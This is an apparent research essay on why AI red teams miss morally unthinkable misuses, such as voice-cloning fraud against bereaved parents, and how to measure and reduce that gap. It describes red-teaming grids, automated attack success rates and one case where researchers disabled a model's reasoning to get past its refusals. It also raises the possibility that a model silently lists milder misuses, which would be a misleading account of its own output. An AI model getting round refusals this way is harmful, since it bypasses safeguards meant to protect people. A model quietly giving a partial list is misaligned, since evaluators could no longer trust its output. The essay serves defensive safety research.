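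The order of the work can also affect which threats a team finds. Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared two techniques in industry, one that considers risk early and one that leaves it until last. The group that considered risk early found twice as many high-priority threats and discussed in detail whether they were feasible. The other group found more medium and low-priority threats and finished ahead of time. So a team worried about missing the gravest misuses may do better to ask early which outcomes would be worst.

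The evidence is mixed, and the Software Engineering Institute doesn't recommend any one of the twelve methods in its summary over the others. Mead proposes a hybrid in which a team brainstorms with Security Cards, invents attackers, removes the unlikely ones and then works out the remaining threats in detail. During the brainstorming, nobody may exclude an idea because it seems unlikely or illogical. This rule should keep the team from dropping the case of the dead child at that stage, but the team could still remove it later by deciding that nobody is that cruel.

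### Instructions that a program generates

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, applied a grid of this kind to human red teaming of AI. For each attempt, a program filled in a template with values for up to five parameters: which safety rule to make the model break, how aggressively to try, what kind of use to imitate, a topic the tester chose and, for rules about hate speech and stereotypes, which demographic group to target. In January 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations this way.

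The program picks the values at random, so testers can't avoid an unpleasant combination by overlooking it. Weidinger and colleagues wanted to stop testers from concentrating on familiar or easy targets, and they got a fairly even spread across race and gender, except for groups for which they couldn't recruit enough people.

The evidence that this improves coverage is weaker. The researchers compared a sample of STAR conversations with samples from two earlier exercises with more open briefs, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON security conference. They also included conversations that real users had flagged because the model did something undesired. They used software to place similar conversations close together, then divided them into 20 groups by topic.

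Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions don't give broader coverage than structured ones. But in one passage they credit STAR with good coverage and low clustering, while in the caption to the same chart they describe both as similar to the other approaches. They also acknowledge that the exercises differed in much more than their instructions. STAR seems to have given organizers more control over where testers looked, without clearly increasing coverage.

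In the Anthropic sample, 1,361 of 3,767 conversations (36 per cent) fell into the two topic groups about crime and malicious acts, compared with 165 of 3,976 (4 per cent) in the STAR sample. Anthropic's testers could choose their own topics, and many chose wrongdoing straight away, which counts against the broad version of the hypothesis. STAR's testers mostly worked on stereotypes, racism and medical topics because their instructions told them to. A grid can therefore steer people away from serious misuse if it was designed to study something else. The topic groups are too coarse to show whether anyone in either exercise thought of an unfamiliar and extreme wrong.

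People can also use only a limited amount of structure. Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five parameters because each one adds to what a tester has to keep in mind. They suggest that specialists, who may find the instructions constraining, could treat them as a starting point.

More recent simulations by Feffer and colleagues give some idea of what to put in such instructions. Attacks succeeded 21.7 per cent of the time when the original instructions included worked examples, and 14.4 per cent when they didn't. The success rate was 15.1 per cent with explicit definitions of harm and 18.7 per cent without them. The researchers suggest that examples give the attacker a pattern to imitate, while definitions set a boundary and may trigger refusals. But they didn't vary examples and definitions separately from the rest of the instructions, so other differences between the five templates could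 explain both results.

Imitating examples is useful when the aim is a successful attack, but it could make a threat list less varied. Human evaluators who see a worked example about a fake bank manager may produce ten more examples about fake officials. An organizer who wants variety should probably choose examples that have little in common.

Automated red teaming can work through a long list more persistently than people can. In *AutoPI* (2026), a system guided by a taxonomy succeeded with 31 of 34 classes of technique, while the best competing system succeeded with 22. The count has the same weakness as the STRIDE study, because it can't include a class the taxonomy left out. It also covers ways to attack a system, not the people who might be harmed.

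### Omissions that a list conceals

This weakness leads to the main objection to structured methods. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the possible reasons a car might not start into branches. Some people saw a version with whole branches missing. They should have judged it much more likely that the cause was something not shown, but they hardly adjusted their estimates. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to the omissions.

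Evaluators who fill in a grid are in a similar position. A grid with no row for grieving people doesn't look wrong, and a team that has filled every cell has good reason to feel thorough. A team with a rough brainstormed list might suspect that it had missed something. So if the people who wrote a checklist share moral impossibility bias, the checklist could hide the gap and pass it on to everyone who uses it.

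Adding a row marked "other" is unlikely to solve this, because the fault tree had a branch for all other problems and people gave it too little weight.

Scandariato and colleagues saw similar overconfidence among their students. The students rated the steps of STRIDE as easy or of normal difficulty and didn't seem to realize how much they were missing. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them (ρ = 0.81), perhaps because they better understood how much there was to find.

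Teams can also miss threats because of their assumptions. In STRIDE, a threat counts only if it is possible under the team's assumptions about the system. One of the student teams assumed unlimited storage, which removed some threats from its analysis. Van Landuyt and Joosen (2021), in *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling*, point out that in practice people leave such assumptions implicit. The assumption "Our customers would never do that to a grieving family" could rule out threats in the same way, and nobody could challenge it because nobody would have written it down. Teams could reduce this risk by recording a reason for every threat they rule out.

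The objection is strongest for a checklist of complete misuses, because each entry is there only if someone thought of the whole act. It is weaker for a grid, whose writers only have to think of ingredients such as "money" and "someone grieving". Moral impossibility bias should not make them overlook either. They may miss "someone grieving" because they are young, busy or unimaginative, but ordinary remedies may fix that kind of omission. Some ingredients, however, are repellent in themselves, such as the motive of enjoying another person's suffering. A grid without that motive would miss a whole class of cruel acts, and the writers' own moral sense could be to blame.

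### Where to find the missing categories

A team can take categories from records of real incidents, which don't depend on anyone's imagination. For example, Mead based Mike on an Australian who was convicted after a sewage release in 2000, a crime that few teams would have invented but any team can now use. A record is more useful if the team breaks it into ingredients, because an ingredient like "rejected job applicant" can help the team think of many other crimes.

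The source of the records also matters. Of the 3,165 conversations in the STAR comparison that real users had flagged, only 13 were classified as requests for help with malicious acts. This is to be expected, because someone who gets help with a fraud has no reason to complain. A list of categories based on user complaints would help evaluators find bad advice and faulty code, but it would be nearly useless for finding crime. Police reports and victims' accounts should be better for that purpose.

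People can also make their lists separately and compare them afterwards. This stops the first speaker from setting the direction, and writing privately, as people do in a premortem, makes awkward ideas easier to share. The STRIDE results suggest how much pooling might add. If three teams each found 36 per cent of the threats, and what one team missed was unrelated to what the others missed, together they would find 1 − 0.64³, or about 74 per cent. Real teams would miss some of the same threats, so the gain would be smaller.

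Pooling helps less when everyone misses the same thing, as when no team using a particular method in Mead's comparison found certain types of threat. It would therefore make sense to give the groups different methods, such as Security Cards for one and Persona non Grata for another. But if moral impossibility bias caused the omission, a new method will help only if it supplies an ingredient that the old one lacked.

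The Software Engineering Institute tried something similar with 108 students. Teams of three or four each invented attackers for a drone system, and the researchers had a five-step process for merging these attackers into new personas and checking for redundancy. Mead presents only one example of a merged result and says the study didn't evaluate it quantitatively.

Outside contributors may bring categories that insiders lack. In *An experimental evaluation of bow-tie analysis for security*, Meland, Bernsmed and colleagues compared security experts with graduate students who were new to security modelling. As a group, the students covered most of the threats that the experts identified and found additional ones. But the situation was familiar and its scope was well defined, and a single newcomer would probably do worse than the group.

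In STAR, members of the targeted demographic group carried out half of the attacks against that group, but they were not significantly more successful than outsiders. When people judged the results for hate speech, however, annotators from the targeted group said that the model had broken the rule in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for other annotators. By analogy, bereaved parents might not be especially good at inventing frauds against themselves, but they might see danger in a scenario that other evaluators had dismissed as implausible.

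Outsiders won't help a red team much if they find the same acts unthinkable. The most useful ones are probably people who have come across these acts, such as fraud investigators, victims' advocates and bereavement counsellors.

### Language models as contributors

A language model could quickly fill in all 256 combinations, without the fatigue or embarrassment that can hinder people. Researchers have built tools on this principle. AHA! (Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) pairs problematic behaviors of an AI system with the people they might affect, then has crowdworkers and a language model complete short stories about the harm. The crowdworkers and the model together produced more varied examples of harm than either did alone. Farsight (Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows related news incidents to people building an AI application. It also shows them uses, affected people and harms that a model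 suggests. People in its user study became better at identifying harms on their own after using it.

Both results are promising, but a varied list of harms can still be incomplete. The tools also deal with harms of every kind, including many that nobody intends, so evidence that they improve a general list doesn't show that they help people identify the acts they find morally unthinkable.

Long lists can also be a problem. An early Microsoft tool for STRIDE generated a very long list of threats, and users had to delete the ones that didn't apply. Microsoft later replaced it with a tool that left this part to the analyst. An evaluator with 256 suggestions from a model would have to delete most of them, perhaps after a glance at each. Morality affects such quick judgments most, so a long list could move the bias from the first step to the second.

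Teams can also give a model a role. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for automated red-teamers typically open by telling the model its identity and goal, for example that it is an "expert red-teaming assistant". That role is a colleague of the evaluator rather than an offender. A closer equivalent of Persona non Grata would give the model a particular offender's circumstances and motives and ask whom that person would choose as a victim. This could add variety if the personas really differ, but the person who chooses them may pick only the kinds of offender they find easy to imagine. Feffer and colleagues also say that nobody has tested whether role-play affects how well people or models elicit harm.

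A model may refuse to help. In the simulations by Feffer and colleagues, the model that wrote the attacks refused when it could reason first, so the researchers turned its reasoning off. Naming a type of misuse is less dangerous than writing an attack, so a model that refuses to write the attack might still name the misuse. If models refuse most often for the gravest acts, their lists will omit the same misuses that moral impossibility bias would lead people to omit, although the cause would be safety training. An open refusal is easy to notice. It would be worse if the model listed ten milder misuses instead, because the team would have no sign that anything was missing.

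There is also evidence that language models share the human pull towards the ideal. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad et al., 2025) found that when a model picks an example from many possibilities, its choice tends to shift from what is statistically typical towards what is desirable. A model with this tendency might suggest misuses that are too mild, as a human evaluator might. But asking for misuses could change what the model treats as a good answer, just as people readily think of harmful acts when asked. The result is a reason to check models for the bias, but not to assume that their threat lists have it.

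Feffer and colleagues encountered a milder version of the problem. While reviewing red-teaming instructions, they asked an AI research tool to compare the different types, and merged its output with their own conclusions where the two overlapped. They checked every claim against the sources, but acknowledge that the tool may have influenced which features they noticed. Such checks can catch false claims, but not features that both the people and the tool missed.

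The order of work could limit this influence. Evaluators could finish their own lists before they see the model's, so that its suggestions can't narrow their search. They could also ask the model for more rows before asking it for misuses. For example, a model has little reason to refuse the question "Who might hear a cloned voice and be unusually willing to believe it?", and "people who have lost a child" is a likely answer.

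## Measuring the gap and testing a remedy

A remedy can make a threat list longer without adding any of the misuses that evaluators find unthinkable. To detect this, researchers need to know which misuses a person left out and whether that person would have accepted them as real threats. No published study seems to have measured this for AI misuse, but decision researchers have used a suitable method on a different kind of list.

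### Recall first, then recognition

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, studied how completely people can list what they want from an important decision. In the first study, MBA students imagined choosing a business school and wrote down every objective they could think of that mattered to them. They then saw a master list of 28 objectives, ticked the relevant ones, and matched these to their own lists. Objectives that a student ticked but hadn't written down were ones the student cared about but had failed to think of.

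The 62 students in the analysis ticked 13.6 objectives on average, but had listed only 6.0 of these themselves. In the second study, 70 executive MBA students had listed 6.6 of the 14.3 they ticked, and 35 per cent had left out the objective they later ranked most important. In the third study, 28 students who were about to choose a summer internship had a week to think and received a reminder partway through, but listed only 6.8 of the 14.8 they ticked. They rated the objectives they had overlooked as nearly as important as the ones they had listed (6.8 and 7.4 on a nine-point scale).

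Laziness doesn't seem to explain the omissions. If it did, the students who listed the fewest objectives should have recognized the most new ones, but the correlation between the two numbers was slightly positive and not significant (r = 0.18). The students also matched the lists generously. One of them matched "multicultural and multidisciplinary" coworkers to the chance to meet senior managers. Bond and colleagues therefore think the students' own lists were even less complete than measured.

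A study of evaluators could follow the same steps. Participants would list misuses of the voice-cloning assistant, then see a prepared list of scenarios and mark the ones they consider feasible. But participants may accept a scenario too easily because its presence on the list suggests that somebody considers it feasible. The list should therefore include a few scenarios the assistant clearly can't carry out, such as reading a listener's thoughts. Anyone who accepts several of these probably isn't paying attention.

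### Matching the scenarios

The prepared list needs morally forbidden scenarios and milder ones that are otherwise similar. A milder match for impersonating a dead child might be imitating a long-retired sports commentator to sell worthless souvenirs to fans. It takes the same skill, seems about as obscure, and could cost each victim as much money, but most people would find it much less wrong.

The researchers should have other people rate every scenario for wrongness, difficulty, familiarity and perceived frequency, and for how strange and pointless it seems, rather than rely on their own impressions. The raters can't also be participants, because participants have to try to think of the scenarios before seeing them. The researchers would then keep the pairs that differ clearly in wrongness and hardly at all on the other ratings.

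Harm is the hardest thing to match. The parents and the fans could lose the same sum, but the parents would suffer far more, and their suffering is much of what makes the fraud so wrong. This mismatch should work against the hypothesis, because evaluators look for serious harm and so have more reason to list the fraud against the parents.

The people who write the prepared list may share the bias. Bond and colleagues built their internship list partly from what the students had written. A misuse list built only from participants' answers would leave out anything that no participant thought of, which is what the study is meant to find. Some of the forbidden scenarios should therefore come from records of real crimes.

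Both kinds of scenario also need the same level of detail, because an entry that says only "fraud" will match far more people's lists than one that specifies the victim's age and occupation.

### The size of the gap

For each participant, let g be the share of accepted scenarios that the person had already listed unprompted:

g = (accepted scenarios the person had listed) ÷ (all scenarios the person accepted)

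The researchers calculate g separately for mild and forbidden scenarios, and the gap is g(mild) − g(forbidden). The students in all three studies of objectives had a g of about 0.45, but there was no gap to calculate because their lists had no moral contrast.

Suppose a typical evaluator accepts 20 mild scenarios and 20 forbidden ones, and had already listed 8 of the mild ones and 5 of the forbidden ones. With a remedy, the evaluator lists 11 of the mild ones and 9 of the forbidden ones.

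| | g(mild) | g(forbidden) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the remedy | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| With the remedy | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The remedy in this invented example lengthens the lists and also reduces the bias, because it helps more with forbidden scenarios than with mild ones. If it had raised both figures by 0.15, the lists would be longer but the gap would be the same. Such a remedy would not correct a moral bias, but a company might reasonably want it anyway, because it would add more of the worst misuses to the company's list.

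The distinction matters because many remedies probably lead people to list more items. In *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) found that people listed more objectives, with no loss of quality, when researchers showed them category names, or challenged them to do better and warned them that important objectives were missing. Sample objectives helped less, as did a challenge without the warning. These results suggest easy remedies to try on threat lists, but they can't show whether the extra entries would include morally unthinkable misuses.

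The difference in g can be misleading when people list few scenarios. If a remedy raised g from 0.10 to 0.40 for mild scenarios and from 0.05 to 0.20 for forbidden ones, the gap would grow from 0.05 to 0.20, although participants would still be half as likely to list a forbidden scenario as a mild one. The researchers should also report the ratio, and decide before collecting data which measure they will base their conclusion on.

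The gap also misses one form of the bias. Because g counts only scenarios that a participant accepts, a scenario such as impersonating a dead child drops out of the calculation if an evaluator sees it on the prepared list and decides that nobody could do it. Someone might accept 16 of 20 mild scenarios and 10 of 20 forbidden ones, and have listed half of the accepted scenarios in each group. The gap would be zero, even though the person had listed 8 mild scenarios and only 5 forbidden ones. The study therefore has to compare acceptance rates too. A difference in g suggests that people didn't think of the forbidden acts or kept quiet about them, whereas a difference in acceptance suggests that they considered the acts and rejected them.

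### Estimating threats that nobody listed

The gap covers only scenarios on the researchers' list, but a company would also like to know how many threats are on nobody's list. Biologists counting wild animals face a similar problem and often use a method called capture-recapture. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second sample. If half of the second sample has marks, the first sample probably included about half of the population. With n₁ animals in the first sample, n₂ in the second and m in both, the estimated total is n₁ × n₂ ÷ m.

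Software engineers have adapted this method by treating each inspector as a trap and each defect as an animal. Two red teams could do the same with threats. But the formula assumes that every threat is equally easy to find, and moral impossibility bias would make that assumption false.

Suppose a system has 60 ordinary threats and 40 forbidden ones, and two teams search it independently. Each team has a 0.5 probability of finding each ordinary threat and a 0.1 probability of finding each forbidden one, so it can expect to find 30 ordinary threats and 4 forbidden ones. The expected number found by both teams is 60 × 0.5² + 40 × 0.1² = 15.4. The estimated total is then 34 × 34 ÷ 15.4, or about 75, when the true total is 100.

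Together, the teams have found about 53 different threats and missed 47, of which 32 are forbidden. The estimate puts the number missed at only about 22 because the teams often find the same threats, which makes their search look thorough. But almost all of those shared threats are ordinary. If neither team could think of any forbidden threat, the estimated total would be exactly 60, and the data would contain no sign of the other 40.

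In theory, the teams could fix this by estimating the two kinds separately, since 30 × 30 ÷ 15 gives 60 and 4 × 4 ÷ 0.4 gives 40. But two teams with these chances would have no forbidden threat in common about two times in three, and the formula would then require dividing by zero.

Using more teams helps if the bias is moderate. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested several versions of capture-recapture on documents that NASA professionals had inspected, each with 15 to 29 known defects. The estimates were generally too low, and no version was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. Briand and colleagues recommend a version called the jackknife, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest form estimates the total as the number of defects found plus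 most of the number that only one inspector found.

With four teams in the example above, this simple jackknife would estimate about 90 threats, a considerable improvement. But if each team's chance of finding a forbidden threat were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the estimate would fall to about 70. The method is therefore least reliable when the shared bias is strongest. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates, and improved the estimates with a correction based on experience. Red teams have no comparable experience, because nobody has ever learned the true number of threats to a system.

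*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea but starts with what a system does rather than what people imagine. It estimates the probability that the next session with an AI system will produce a kind of failure that testers haven't seen. If many kinds of failure have appeared only once, others probably remain unseen. The method gives an upper limit on this probability that remains valid however often the developer checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as the limit is low enough. In a trial with records of real coding sessions, it gave tighter limits than simpler methods.

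This approach doesn't require anyone to think of a fraud in advance, but someone still has to recognize it. Li and colleagues need a rule for what counts as a failure, and that rule might count a recording in which a child's voice asks for help as a success. They also need test sessions that represent real use or differ from it in known ways, and fraudsters are unlikely to volunteer as testers. Even a valid limit applies only to how often new failures occur, so an extremely cruel but rare misuse could stay below it.

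### Measuring bias in skilled attackers

Research on how cyber attackers think is a young field, according to *Risk Psychology & Cyber-Attack Tactics* (2025), because earlier studies mostly looked at attackers' skills. The largest effort so far may be GAMBiT, a project that a US intelligence research agency funded to find out whether defenders can exploit attackers' biases. For *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)*, Beltz, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 61 people with hacking skills each spend two eight-hour days trying to break into a simulated company network and steal data. In two of the three rounds, the researchers planted misleading cues in the network, each meant to trigger one of five biases, such as persisting with a failing plan because of the effort already spent on it.

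For each cue, experts described a more rational response and a more biased one. For example, when an account's name suggested that it had administrator privileges, the more rational response was to check, and the more biased one was to assume it did. Software then counted both kinds of response in the activity logs, although the researchers revised the counting rules between rounds.

The cues seem to have distracted the attackers. On average, the control group aimed 68 per cent of their commands at machines on the route to the most valuable data, compared with 50 per cent in the later group that had cues (p = .003). The control group also got further into the network, but this difference was barely significant (p = .0495), and most participants in every group made almost no progress.

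It is less clear that the intended biases were responsible. The misleading account names had no detectable effect on how often attackers used administrator accounts. An unbiased attacker might also spend time on a file that looked promising, and the two groups took part in different months.

A study of threat lists would face the same problem, since a gap between mild and forbidden scenarios wouldn't prove that default possibility judgments cause it. To test whether they do, researchers could ask another group to judge within a second and a half whether each scenario is possible. If default judgments cause the gap, evaluators should most often miss the scenarios that this group most often calls impossible, even among scenarios that are equally wrong.

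The recognition stage is necessary because logs record what attackers do, and an evaluator who never thinks of a fraud leaves nothing to record. In *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* by Beltz, Doty and colleagues (2025), participants reported every hour which techniques they had intended to use and which they had used. Evaluators could similarly note the ideas they considered and rejected, before they forget them.

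None of the five biases concerned morality, so GAMBiT doesn't show whether skilled attackers have moral impossibility bias. It does weaken the assumption that expertise protects people from bias in general. Beltz and colleagues mention a related study of 111 cybersecurity experts, in which 81 per cent of the biases known from earlier research also appeared in cybersecurity tasks.

### How many people and how many scenarios

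*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that developers should measure harmful capability uplift, which is how much an AI system increases a person's ability to cause harm beyond what ordinary tools allow. It explains that human studies of this are difficult because researchers can't ask participants to carry out a real attack. They have to use safer substitute tasks, and people's performance on these may not predict what they could do in reality. The paper lists nine public evaluations of this kind. Four don't include the number of participants, and the largest had 100 people in groups of 25.

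A listing study avoids part of this difficulty, because naming a type of misuse is much safer than attempting it. But it is still a substitute for real red teaming, since a volunteer who lists misuses for an hour has no product to release, no manager and no colleagues in the room.

The paper recommends planning for 95 per cent power, or a 95 per cent chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. It sets this unusually high standard because overlooking a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. That reasoning is sound and applies here too, since a study that wrongly concluded that evaluators don't have the bias would discourage anyone from correcting it.

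Suppose that each participant accepts 12 scenarios of each kind and that the figures in the table above are correct. This standard would then require roughly 21 people to detect the gap of 0.15, and roughly 400 people in each group to detect that a remedy had reduced it to 0.10. Both numbers are minimums because they ignore differences between participants.

Recruiting 400 professional red-teamers for each remedy is not feasible. For the last two rounds of GAMBiT, 238 people expressed interest, 73 passed the skills test and 42 finished. A sensible plan would be to look for the gap in a few dozen professionals and compare remedies in a large sample of the public. The second study would show which remedies work on novices, who may be most likely to have the bias.

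Adding participants can't make up for having too few scenarios. If the true gap varied between scenario pairs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average gap from a study with 12 pairs would have a standard error of about 0.06, even with a million participants. Researchers who treated all the answers as independent would understate this uncertainty and could mistake the effect of a few odd pairs for a general tendency. The comparison between remedies would be less affected, because every group would see the same pairs.

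Every group also needs the same amount of time, or a remedy could seem to work only because people spent longer on the task. If the remedy is a language model, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* suggests comparing people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Without results from the model alone, researchers couldn't tell whether people had thought of more misuses or had copied the model's.

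Finding no significant gap wouldn't by itself show that there isn't one. The researchers would have to rule out any gap large enough to matter, for example one larger than 0.05 in either direction.

### Scoring the lists

In the studies of MBA students, people matched their objectives too generously, so independent raters should decide whether an entry matches a prepared scenario. The raters shouldn't know which remedy a participant received. They can also score entries that match no prepared scenario, which the gap doesn't count.

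The obvious measures are how many different misuses participants list and how novel, severe and feasible those misuses are. Each is misleading by itself. Participants can raise the number by listing variations on a prank call, or raise novelty by suggesting things that make no sense. Severity rises if a remedy makes them think only of massacres, and feasibility rises if they list only frauds that were recently in the news. A remedy is more convincing if it increases the number of misuses that are novel, severe and feasible at the same time.

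Raters may share the bias, and hiding the remedy from them doesn't prevent this. A rater who thinks "nobody could do that" will mark an unthinkable misuse as infeasible, and the participant who thought of it will get no credit. Time to reflect should make this less common, but when it happens, it hides exactly the entries that a successful remedy should produce.

The researchers could reduce this risk by asking raters narrower questions, such as what skill and access the misuse would require, instead of whether anybody could do it. They could also mix in disguised accounts of real crimes. If raters call the cruellest of these crimes infeasible more often than the rest, their other scores need correcting. Fraud investigators would be good raters as well as contributors.

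### Ideas that people keep to themselves

Participants who think of vile ideas but don't write them down will have a low g for forbidden scenarios, and this alone could produce the whole gap. One check is to tell a random half of the participants that their lists are anonymous and the other half that colleagues will see their names. If the gap is much larger among participants who expect to be named, people are withholding ideas. An equal gap in both groups would count against embarrassment in front of colleagues as the cause, but some people may be unwilling to write down a cruel idea even anonymously.

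The researchers could also ask participants whether they had thought of each accepted scenario they didn't list. The answers would need cautious treatment, because some people may wrongly believe they had thought of a scenario before seeing it, and others may not admit that they had. Asking about the mild scenarios too would be more informative, because false memories should affect answers about both kinds, whereas embarrassment should mainly affect answers about the forbidden ones.

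### Ethical limits

The prepared list contains cruel acts, some of which participants may never have considered, so each entry should name only the type of misuse, not how to carry it out. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes that national AI safety institutes hold the plans for sensitive studies in secure registries, where independent experts can review them before data collection begins. This would let the researchers commit to their pairs and analysis without publishing the list or the hypothesis, which participants shouldn't see in advance.

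Some participants will find the task distressing, especially anyone who has lost a child. They need a clear warning before they agree to take part, support afterwards, and the freedom to skip any scenario. People will probably skip the worst scenarios most often, so the researchers can record each skip as a separate type of answer. Dropping the skips would lose the cases the study is about, and counting them as rejections would treat people who were distressed as if they didn't believe the scenario.
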